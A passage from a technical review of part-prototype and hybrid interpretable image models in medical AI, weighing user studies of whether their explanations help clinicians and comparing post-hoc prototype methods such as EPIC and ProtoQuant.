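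The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers aren't trained to estimate fetal age by eye, so they had good reason to defer to a model. Radiologists have more skill at reading mammograms and might respond differently. None of the ten clinicians had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and they received only written instructions and demonstration videos. People who used the explanations for months might learn when to ignore them.

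### The EEG study and its missing comparison

A study of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, reported a much larger benefit. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype model that sorts recordings of intensive care patients into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". *NEJM AI* published a later version, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

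Eight medical workers, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. None was an EEG specialist. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to have the model's help in the first round and the others in the second. This is better than a fixed order because it helps separate the model's effect from that of practice.

Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it. All eight users improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. The five who worked unaided first gained 27 points on average, and the three who had the model first gained 20. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement, but it cannot explain most of it. Decisions took 32 seconds on average with the model and 25 without it.

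However, the study did not test users with the predictions alone. With the model's help, users saw a similar EEG from the training data beside a bar chart of the predicted probability of each class. They could have ignored the similar EEG and chosen the class with the highest bar. The gain of 24 points measures the effect of the whole display, so how much of it came from the explanation is unknown. In the study of fetal age, the average error fell by 9.2 days over the three stages, and predictions alone accounted for 7.8 of those days.

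It is unclear from the users' comments whether the explanations helped. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", while another thought the AI struggled most to find comparable EEGs. Users agreed with one another on 62% of recordings with the model and 47% without it, but some of that agreement would have come from following the same bar chart, even if the explanations did not help.

According to a Duke University press release carried by Medical Xpress (2024), the users also did better than people using a similar black box in an earlier study. This comparison does not replace a control group, because differences in users, recordings or instructions between the two studies could affect the result. A fair test would randomly assign the same kind of users to receive predictions with or without prototypes.

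In the same release, Rudin said the interpretable model was more accurate than the black box. The average AUROC was 0.91 for ProtoPMed-EEG and 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the black box. But Barnett and colleagues started training ProtoPMed-EEG from SPaRCNet's weights and combined features from 50 seconds of EEG, whereas SPaRCNet was designed for 10-second samples. The extra input could explain the difference in AUROC. That difference is also less certain than it looks, because each patient supplied many recordings. When the researchers repeatedly drew random sets of patients, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUROC in 77% of the draws.

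The test recordings were also clearer than many a hospital would see, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which experts largely agreed. The model's average AUROC fell to 0.85 on recordings from a second hospital, which the users did not classify.

ProtoPMed-EEG is also not strictly a part-prototype model, because it joins the features from five 10-second windows into one vector and compares this vector with 45 prototypes, each representing a whole recording. Users therefore do not have to judge whether a highlighted patch produced the match. Even if the explanations caused part of the gain, matching small patches of a scan might not work as well.

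### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Larger studies have tested people without medical training. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 50 participants each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heatmaps, Grad-CAM (the post-hoc method described earlier) and BagNet (an interpretable model that adds up evidence from small regions of an image).

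In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations. The last column of the table covers photographs the model classified correctly, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

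| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet did best by a small margin, with participants accepting its correct predictions 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. The difference was 5 points for Grad-CAM. But participants did much better with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet in the distinction task, so the experiments do not show that prototypes are generally better or worse than post-hoc heatmaps.

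The distinction task matters more for safety when the model is wrong, because the user then has to reject its first choice. Participants chose the correct species in 26.4% of those cases with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, both close to guessing. Kim and colleagues did not report this test for the two prototype models.

They conclude that explanations lead people to believe predictions, including wrong ones. Their experiments cannot establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging them, since the species names were hidden. The results do show that people who were given explanations often failed to recognise errors.

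The displays were also simpler than the models' full explanations. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matching patches but not most details of the calculation. For ProtoTree, they followed only the last two of up to ten decisions in the tree. Even so, the ProtoPNet experiments took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as those with Grad-CAM. A busy clinic might not accept the extra time without a clear benefit.

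### Similar to the model but not to people

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings were practically unrelated to the model's scores (correlation 0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value seems to mean agreement. Neither was significant, but this is weaker evidence that the ratings and scores are unrelated. The p-values match a calculation on ten data points, presumably the ten displayed prototypes in order of similarity, which is too few for even a correlation of −0.52 to be significant.

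Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, studied the question with more models and simpler choices. They trained six part-prototype models on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Workers on Mechanical Turk then completed three kinds of task:

- **Prototype:** decide whether the highlighted patch shows a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car.
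- **Match:** decide whether the prototype and the matching region of a new photograph show the same thing.
- **Prediction:** work out which class the model chose from its ten strongest matches.

| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Model's choice identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
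| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches between prototypes and image regions. No model did better on matches, although the claim that "this looks like that" depends on them. Davoodi and colleagues drew the highlighted regions closely around the areas of strong similarity, so the oversized rectangles of the original ProtoPNet cannot be why people rejected the matches. The two radiologists who rated prototypes from breast scans also rejected many of the matches.

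Training may not require a good match. A model classifies a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes, even if it is not very close to any of them. In one test, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven classes of cats and dogs with one prototype per class, although the similarity between these prototypes and the regions they matched was very low.

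The two tasks measured different abilities, so the high scores in the last column don't contradict HIVE. Davoodi and colleagues showed a class number and a relative confidence beside each match. A participant could add up the confidence for each number and choose the class with the highest total without looking at the pictures. The study also used only photographs for which the ten strongest matches were enough to reproduce the model's prediction. ProtoPool met that condition for 12% of its decisions. The results show that people can follow the arithmetic of most part-prototype models, but this does not help them judge whether the matches are sensible or the prediction is right.

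### What people prefer and what helps them

People say they value explanations highly. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would need to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answers were 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. The best recent prototype models lose less accuracy than this on ordinary photographs. But the choice was hypothetical, and the participants had just done poorly at using explanations to detect errors.

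Clinicians prefer some forms of explanation to others. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a black-box model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, the clinicians saw three kinds of post-hoc explanation. An attribution lists how much each fact, such as heart rate, contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual shows which changes in the patient's measurements would have lowered the predicted risk. A rule gives a set of conditions sufficient for the prediction.

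The clinicians preferred attribution. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated it 0.54 for increasing their trust in the predictions, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. It also led them to change their lists of important facts about the patient the most. Eighteen of the 39 clinicians wanted several types of explanation together, and 30 wanted attributions to show only the few most important facts.

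Brown and colleagues' study did not include prototypes, so its result may not apply to ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's list of scored matches is a form of attribution, but the items in the study's lists were facts that clinicians already understood, like the inputs of a point score. The study also shows that a company can offer clinicians a type of explanation they like without replacing its black box.

Brown and colleagues did not measure whether any explanation improved decisions. The model rated all five patients as high-risk, and a clinician on the research team had confirmed that they seemed to be. The participants therefore never had to recognise a false alarm, and trusting the model more could not lead them to a wrong decision.

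The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer the explanations that help them most. In the study of fetal age, clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. But Nicolson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which how useful clinicians rated an explanation did not correlate with how much it influenced their prescriptions. A hospital that chose a program by asking its doctors which explanations they liked might not get the one that helped them most.

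*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 53 that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better understanding and diagnostic accuracy. But 22, including some of the same studies, found that results depended on the format, with some formats causing over-reliance or extra mental effort. Fifty-seven of the 140 studies addressed trust, and 41 of those used clinicians' own reports. Only six checked whether trust or reliance matched the quality of the AI's advice.

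### Trust as a barrier and the size of the missing trial

In an experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, adding explanations did not clearly increase clinicians' trust in a model or their reliance on it. The clinicians were already comfortable with the idea of using machine learning before the experiment, and they moved about two thirds of the way towards the model's estimates without any explanation. These results give little support to the hypothesis the study started from, a version of a common argument for interpretable models. The argument is that doctors avoid black boxes because they do not trust them, and that explanations would remove this obstacle. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial also worked successfully with a program that did not explain its scores.

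Distrust may still matter outside this study. The ten clinicians volunteered for an online exercise that could not harm patients, and they were not deciding whether to buy the software. Doctors who are legally responsible for a diagnosis may be more cautious. The results mean that a company cannot assume prototypes will make clinicians trust its product, and prototypes may make some clinicians trust it less. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to evaluate how well explanations support different users as well as how accurate the software is.

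Detecting a modest benefit would take a much larger trial. Suppose explanations reduce the average error by 1.4 days, and clinicians' responses vary as much as they did in this study, with a standard deviation of 4.3 days. If every clinician worked both with and without explanations, the trial would need about 80 clinicians to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If separate groups worked under each condition, it would need about 230 in each group. Detecting a benefit of one day would take about 150 clinicians, even if all of them worked under both conditions.

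These numbers are rough because they are based on ten people's responses. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 days, which would change the figure of 80 to between 40 and 270. The required sample size also depends on the task. If clinicians' responses to explanations varied as much as the EEG users' responses to the whole display, about 30 clinicians would be enough to detect a gain in accuracy of five percentage points, and about 80 to detect a gain of three.

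Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch the model's mistakes would take more images as well as more people. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, a clinician who assesses 65 images will see six or seven errors, too few to measure how well that person detects them. Researchers could include more images that the model gets wrong, but the clinicians might then learn to distrust the model more than they would in practice.

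The order of the conditions should be random, and each condition should use new images so that clinicians cannot answer from memory. A further group, given post-hoc explanations from an equally accurate black box, would test whether prototypes have an advantage over post-hoc explanations. Brown and colleagues describe their group of 39 clinicians as one of the largest in any user study of explanations, and a trial of 80 would need about twice as many.

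## Adding prototypes to a black-box model instead of replacing it

A company that already sells an accurate black-box model has little reason to replace it with a part-prototype model, because no trial has shown that the explanations help. It could instead keep its model and add prototypes to it. This avoids most of the problems of training a part-prototype model, but it may bring back the weakness of post-hoc explanation that part-prototype models were meant to remove.

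### Retraining or leaving the model alone

Retraining with a prototype layer produces a new model. *AtomEx* (2026), which introduces a way to explain vision transformers, objects that prototype networks therefore explain a different classifier from the one whose decision is in question. If a hospital wants to know why its program flagged a particular scan last week, a newly trained ProtoPNet cannot explain that decision.

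A new model also needs new tests, even if its accuracy hardly changes, because it may make different mistakes. Suppose the black box is right on 88.4% of photographs and the prototype version on 87.6%. The two models could disagree on as few as 0.8% of the photographs if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, or as many as 24% if they never err on the same one. A change like this to Transpara would raise doubts about whether the Swedish trial's results still applied to it. US rules also require a new 510(k) when a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has authorised that kind of change in advance.

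Retraining can also fail. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) tested four existing designs on ImageNet with a ResNet-34 backbone. ProtoPNet was 9.6 percentage points less accurate than the original network, and Deformable ProtoPNet was 11.7 points less accurate. ProtoPool and TesNet ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card even when processing one image at a time.

Leaving the black-box model unchanged preserves its accuracy and the evidence supporting it, but also its faults. To add prototypes, the developer needs access to the model's weights and usually to training images that can serve as examples. *ProDG* (2026) addresses missing training data by using an image generator to create synthetic prototypes from a frozen model's weights. In medicine, a synthetic prototype would not come from a real patient, so a doctor could not look up the biopsy result. Explanations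 from any of these methods still need their own tests of faithfulness and usefulness.

### Splitting the last layer into parts

Tan and colleagues' method suits networks such as ResNet, which average their feature vectors before a linear last layer. For each class, the linear layer has a list of weights, v, as long as a feature vector. The class score is the average, over all cells, of the dot product between the cell's feature vector and v. Tan and colleagues split v into a few prototypes that add up to it:

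v = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Each prototype then has its own heatmap, and the averages of the heatmaps add up to the class score. The method finds the prototypes in three steps:

1. It collects the feature vectors from training images of the class and looks for k patterns that can be added together, in non-negative amounts, to approximate them. Because the patterns cannot cancel one another, they tend to represent parts. With k = 3, the patterns for birds were the head, belly and wing.
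2. It scales the patterns so that their sum comes as close as possible to v.
3. It divides the remainder among the prototypes so that the total is exactly v. An optimisation looks for a division that keeps each prototype's heatmap similar to what it was before.

The predictions stay the same because v is unchanged. But much of the accuracy comes from the remainder in the third step. Without it, ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet was 16.4% with three prototypes per class and 28.4% with ten. Including the remainder restored the original 75.1%.

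In an invented example, the average features of a breast mass are 3, 2 and 1, measuring spikes, brightness and the grain of a particular scanner. The weights for "malignant" are 1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the score is 3 + 1 + 0.4 = 4.4. If the first step finds prototypes only for spikes and brightness, they account for 4.0 points, and the method has to assign them the other 0.4 as well. Splitting it equally gives spikes 3.2 points and brightness 1.2, while assigning it all to spikes gives 3.4 and 1.0. Both explanations add up to the exact score, but neither shows that the scanner's grain contributed 0.4 points.

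The prototypes therefore describe the original prediction, but the network did not compute it from them. Removing one prototype from the sum would change the score by exactly the amount shown, yet many other ways of dividing the score would fit equally well.

The method does have two advantages over ProtoPNet. Every cell of its heatmap contributes to the score, whereas ProtoPNet displays a whole heatmap but uses only the highest value. Its prototypes also matched the same body part across images more consistently, with 62.3% doing so on birds with ResNet-34, compared with 15.1% for ProtoPNet and 53.3% for TesNet.

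### Rearranging the channels

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same kind of network and treats each channel, meaning each position in the feature vector, as a possible prototype. This works badly in an ordinary network because a single channel responds to many things, each of which also activates many other channels.

EPIC multiplies every feature vector by an invertible matrix U, which mixes the channels, and multiplies the last layer's weights by the inverse of U, so the class scores stay the same. For example, a feature vector of (3, 4) and class weights of (1, 2) give a score of 3 + 8 = 11. A suitable rotation turns the vector into (0, 5) and the weights into (−0.4, 2.2). The score is still 11, but now a single channel accounts for all of it. The changes also cancel when the network averages the feature vectors over the grid, because multiplying by U before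 averaging gives the same result as multiplying afterward.

To find U, the program collects the training images that activate each channel most, then adjusts U so that the channel makes up as much of the vector's length as possible at the point of strongest activation. Borycki and colleagues call this ratio purity, which differs from the purity that Nauta and colleagues measured with labelled bird parts. In the example, the rotation raises the ratio from 0.8 to 1. The program repeats the search every two epochs for 20 epochs, which takes up to 16 hours on one GPU for ImageNet. The original weights stay frozen throughout.

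For each prediction, EPIC shows the channels that contributed most to the chosen class, with training images that activate them strongly. The contributions are exact, but the user sees only a few of the 2,048 channels in a ResNet-50. The ranking also ignores channels with negative values, although a negative value multiplied by a negative weight raises the score. The training images only illustrate the channels, since the network does not compare the new image with them. EPIC's prototypes, like Tan and colleagues', describe a prediction that the black box would have made anyway.

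Keeping the black-box model's predictions did not make the explanations useful for catching errors. Borycki and colleagues showed explanations to 60 people per dataset and asked whether the model was right. On birds, participants accepted 61.1% of the correct predictions and 70.6% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 63.7% of the correct predictions and 55.3% of the wrong ones. In a second test, participants had to identify which of two classes the model had chosen, so guessing would give 50%. They succeeded 55% of the time on birds and 57% on ImageNet.

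*PiPS* (2026) extends post-hoc prototypes to segmentation, again without changing the original model's performance, and presents this as breaking the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But a method that leaves the predictions unchanged keeps their accuracy whether its explanations are good or bad.

### Replacing only the last layer

ProtoQuant, the method of Janusz and colleagues, also keeps the backbone frozen but discards the original last layer. Its training has two stages.

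The first stage learns a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors that serve as prototypes, without using class labels. As a rule of thumb, the codebook has ten times as many entries as there are classes. The program assigns each feature vector from the training images to the entry that points in the most similar direction, then moves that entry closer to it. Each entry settles near the average of its assigned vectors, so it may not match the vector of any real patch. Users see the training patches nearest to it.

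The second stage trains a new last layer. At each cell of the grid, the model applies a softmax across the codebook entries, as in PIP-Net, so a higher score for one entry lowers the others. The model keeps each entry's highest value across the image, multiplies it by a non-negative weight for each class and adds up the results to get the class scores. Developers can then delete all but the largest weights. Freezing the backbone cut the time per training epoch on bird images from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds.

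*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) introduced KMEx, an earlier method that also made a black box self-explainable without retraining it, but developers still had to choose the number of prototypes in advance.

ProtoQuant's prototypes cause its predictions, because the image can affect the score only through its matches with the codebook. However, these predictions are no longer the black-box model's.

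| Method | Original predictions | Role of the prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Preserved | Describe the original score, divided into parts afterwards |
| EPIC | Preserved | Describe the original score in rearranged channels |
| ProtoQuant | Not preserved | Produce a new score |

### The limits of a frozen backbone

Carretero and colleagues object that methods such as EPIC and that of Tan and colleagues "explain a representation they cannot reshape". If a backbone gives spiculated and indistinct margins nearly the same feature vector, no prototype added later can separate them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

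Prototypes meant to explain an existing black box should not draw distinctions that the black box cannot make. But ProtoQuant makes its own predictions, so a missing distinction lowers its accuracy.

The usual reply is that large pretrained networks already have most of the features a new task needs. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) tested this on medical images with DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table shows three of the paper's five tasks. The figures are balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, except for chest X-rays, which use AUROC times 100.

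| Model | Skin lesions | Bone marrow cells | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on frozen DINOv3 | 71.1 | 59.4 | 75.2 |
| Attentive probe on frozen DINOv3 | 76.4 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| PIP-Net on frozen DINOv3 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| PNP on frozen DINOv3 | 73.8 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| DDxBasis on frozen DINOv3 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Best published specialised models | 85.3–87.5 | 71.4–75.7 | 82.3–84.4 |

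The attentive probe is a small black-box classifier that learns which patches to weigh most. Two prototype methods, PIP-Net and PNP, did worse than this probe in eight of ten results across the five tasks. The usual prototype designs therefore lowered accuracy on a frozen backbone.

DDxBasis did much better with the same frozen weights, partly because it uses all 12 layers of the backbone instead of only the last. On skin lesions, its best single layer scored 80.0 and the sum of all layers scored 86.1. Much of the loss in the other models therefore came from how they used the backbone rather than from freezing it. But DDxBasis differs from a standard part-prototype model in that it learns 144 "concepts", each computed by a trained attention module, and groups them into four to six axes whose contributions add up exactly to the score. A user can check this sum, but the concepts themselves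 are hard to check.

*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. The researchers made tiny changes to chest X-rays and tested whether a simple classifier could detect them from the output of five frozen transformers. The AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.524, close to guessing, when the classifier used each model's single summary vector for the whole image, and almost 1 when it used only the vectors for the altered patches. On real lesions, the AUROC from the summary vector was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones, while vectors from the marked lesion gave at least 0.899.

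The backbone still held the small details, but the summary lost them. Averaging all the patches did no better on some of the finest changes. This is a serious limit for Tan and colleagues' method and EPIC, which explain networks that average. If such a network misses a small nodule, both methods will give an arithmetically exact explanation of the wrong prediction. ProtoQuant keeps the strongest match, so it could in principle respond to a single patch. However, Muthyala and colleagues gave their classifier the location to examine, and a prototype would have to find that location without help.

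Pretraining also has to suit the images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that DINOv3 was competitive on chest X-rays but well behind specialised models on tissue slides. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, built prototypes on a frozen transformer for endoscopy, the inspection of the digestive tract with a camera. Their method came within a few AUROC points of black-box classifiers using the same features when the transformer had been pretrained on endoscopy images, but the gap was wider when it had been pretrained on ImageNet.

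### Prototypes on large medical models

DINOv3 is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. Other foundation models, called vision-language models, learn from images and text together. Medical researchers have started to add prototypes to both kinds, but rarely to explain anything. Le and colleagues cite nine such studies among the 101 they examined closely, and none of the nine shows part- or case-based explanations.

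Many foundation models describe a whole image with one vector, so prototypes built from those vectors also represent whole images. Researchers use these prototypes as prompts for the foundation model, as a lightweight classifier, or as references for labelling more data. The prototypes also inherit the foundation model's measure of similarity, which may differ from a doctor's.

Explanations are absent partly because Le and colleagues excluded studies that used prototypes only post hoc, which would have ruled out a medical version of EPIC. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis also show that such explanations are possible, because each of their prototypes can be displayed as the nearest patch of a real training image.

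### Explanations in words

A vision-language model can write its own explanation, such as "this mass is suspicious because its margin is spiculated", which a radiologist will find easier to read than a heatmap. But the explanation is another output of the network and may not describe how the network reached its diagnosis. The model might write "spiculated" because the word often accompanies "suspicious" in radiology reports, while the diagnosis depended on a scanner label. One check would be to smooth the margin in the image. If the diagnosis stays the same, it did not depend on the spiculation.

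Adding prototypes to a report generator does not solve this. Le and colleagues describe Dia-LLaMA, which compares a chest CT scan with a normal and an abnormal prototype for each disease. Dia-LLaMA puts the results into a prompt for a language model, which writes the report. The prototypes influence the text, but a reader cannot tell which sentences depend on them. Six of the seven report-generation studies that Le and colleagues examined did not show the prototypes to the reader in any form.

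Vasilakakis and Iakovidis produce text more directly from the classifier's calculation. Their program rates each patch's similarity to every prototype as low, medium or high, and averages the evidence for normal and abnormal tissue. It then writes rules from those ratings, such as "if similarity to abnormal tissue is high, then abnormal". It drops the weaker conditions to keep the rules readable, so a rule can be incomplete, but every condition in it comes from evidence the classifier used.

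DDxBasis, by Huang and colleagues, first calculates its axes, and a vision-language model then suggests clinical names for them. A wrong name does not change the calculation, but it misleads the reader. This risk is real, because one such model, MedSigLIP, could recognize only 4 of 30 features of cell shape and structure in bone marrow cells. Huang and colleagues keep a name only if it passes a statistical test and the result holds on separate images, but blinded clinicians have not yet checked the names.

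### Whether hybrids answer Rudin's objection

Strictly speaking, Rudin's argument that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere does not apply to Tan and colleagues' method or EPIC. Both rewrite the last layer without changing its output, so a developer could discard the original network and run the rewritten one.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) cites evidence that common explanations of vision transformers can be insensitive to the model's weights, or can be altered without changing the prediction. Contributions taken directly from the last layer's weights avoid the first problem, which makes them an improvement on many post-hoc methods.

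The problem returns when the explanation has to be short enough to read. A complete EPIC explanation would list every channel, so showing only the top few is again an approximation. Tan and colleagues' method gives a complete explanation with a few prototypes, but only because it folds the unexplained remainder into them. PCBM-h, which scores images on concepts defined in words, keeps the remainder separate, so readers can at least see how large it is. On chest X-rays, PCBM-h came within 1.1 points of DDxBasis, but Huang and colleagues found that the remainder accounted for 35% to 79% of the model's margin, the lead of the chosen answer over the alternative.

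Rudin's objection applies less to ProtoQuant, because its prototypes produce the prediction. ProtoQuant still relies on an opaque backbone, but so does ProtoPNet, one of the models the hybrids were meant to improve on.

Preserving the original predictions also stops being an advantage once the explanation reveals a fault. Huang and colleagues added green dots to 90% of the melanoma photographs in a training set and 5% of the others. When they moved the dots to other lesions in the test images, accuracy fell to 58.1%. Removing the axis that carried most of the dots' influence raised accuracy to 78.0%. A developer could try the same with an EPIC channel, but the repaired model would make new predictions, and the company would have to validate it again.
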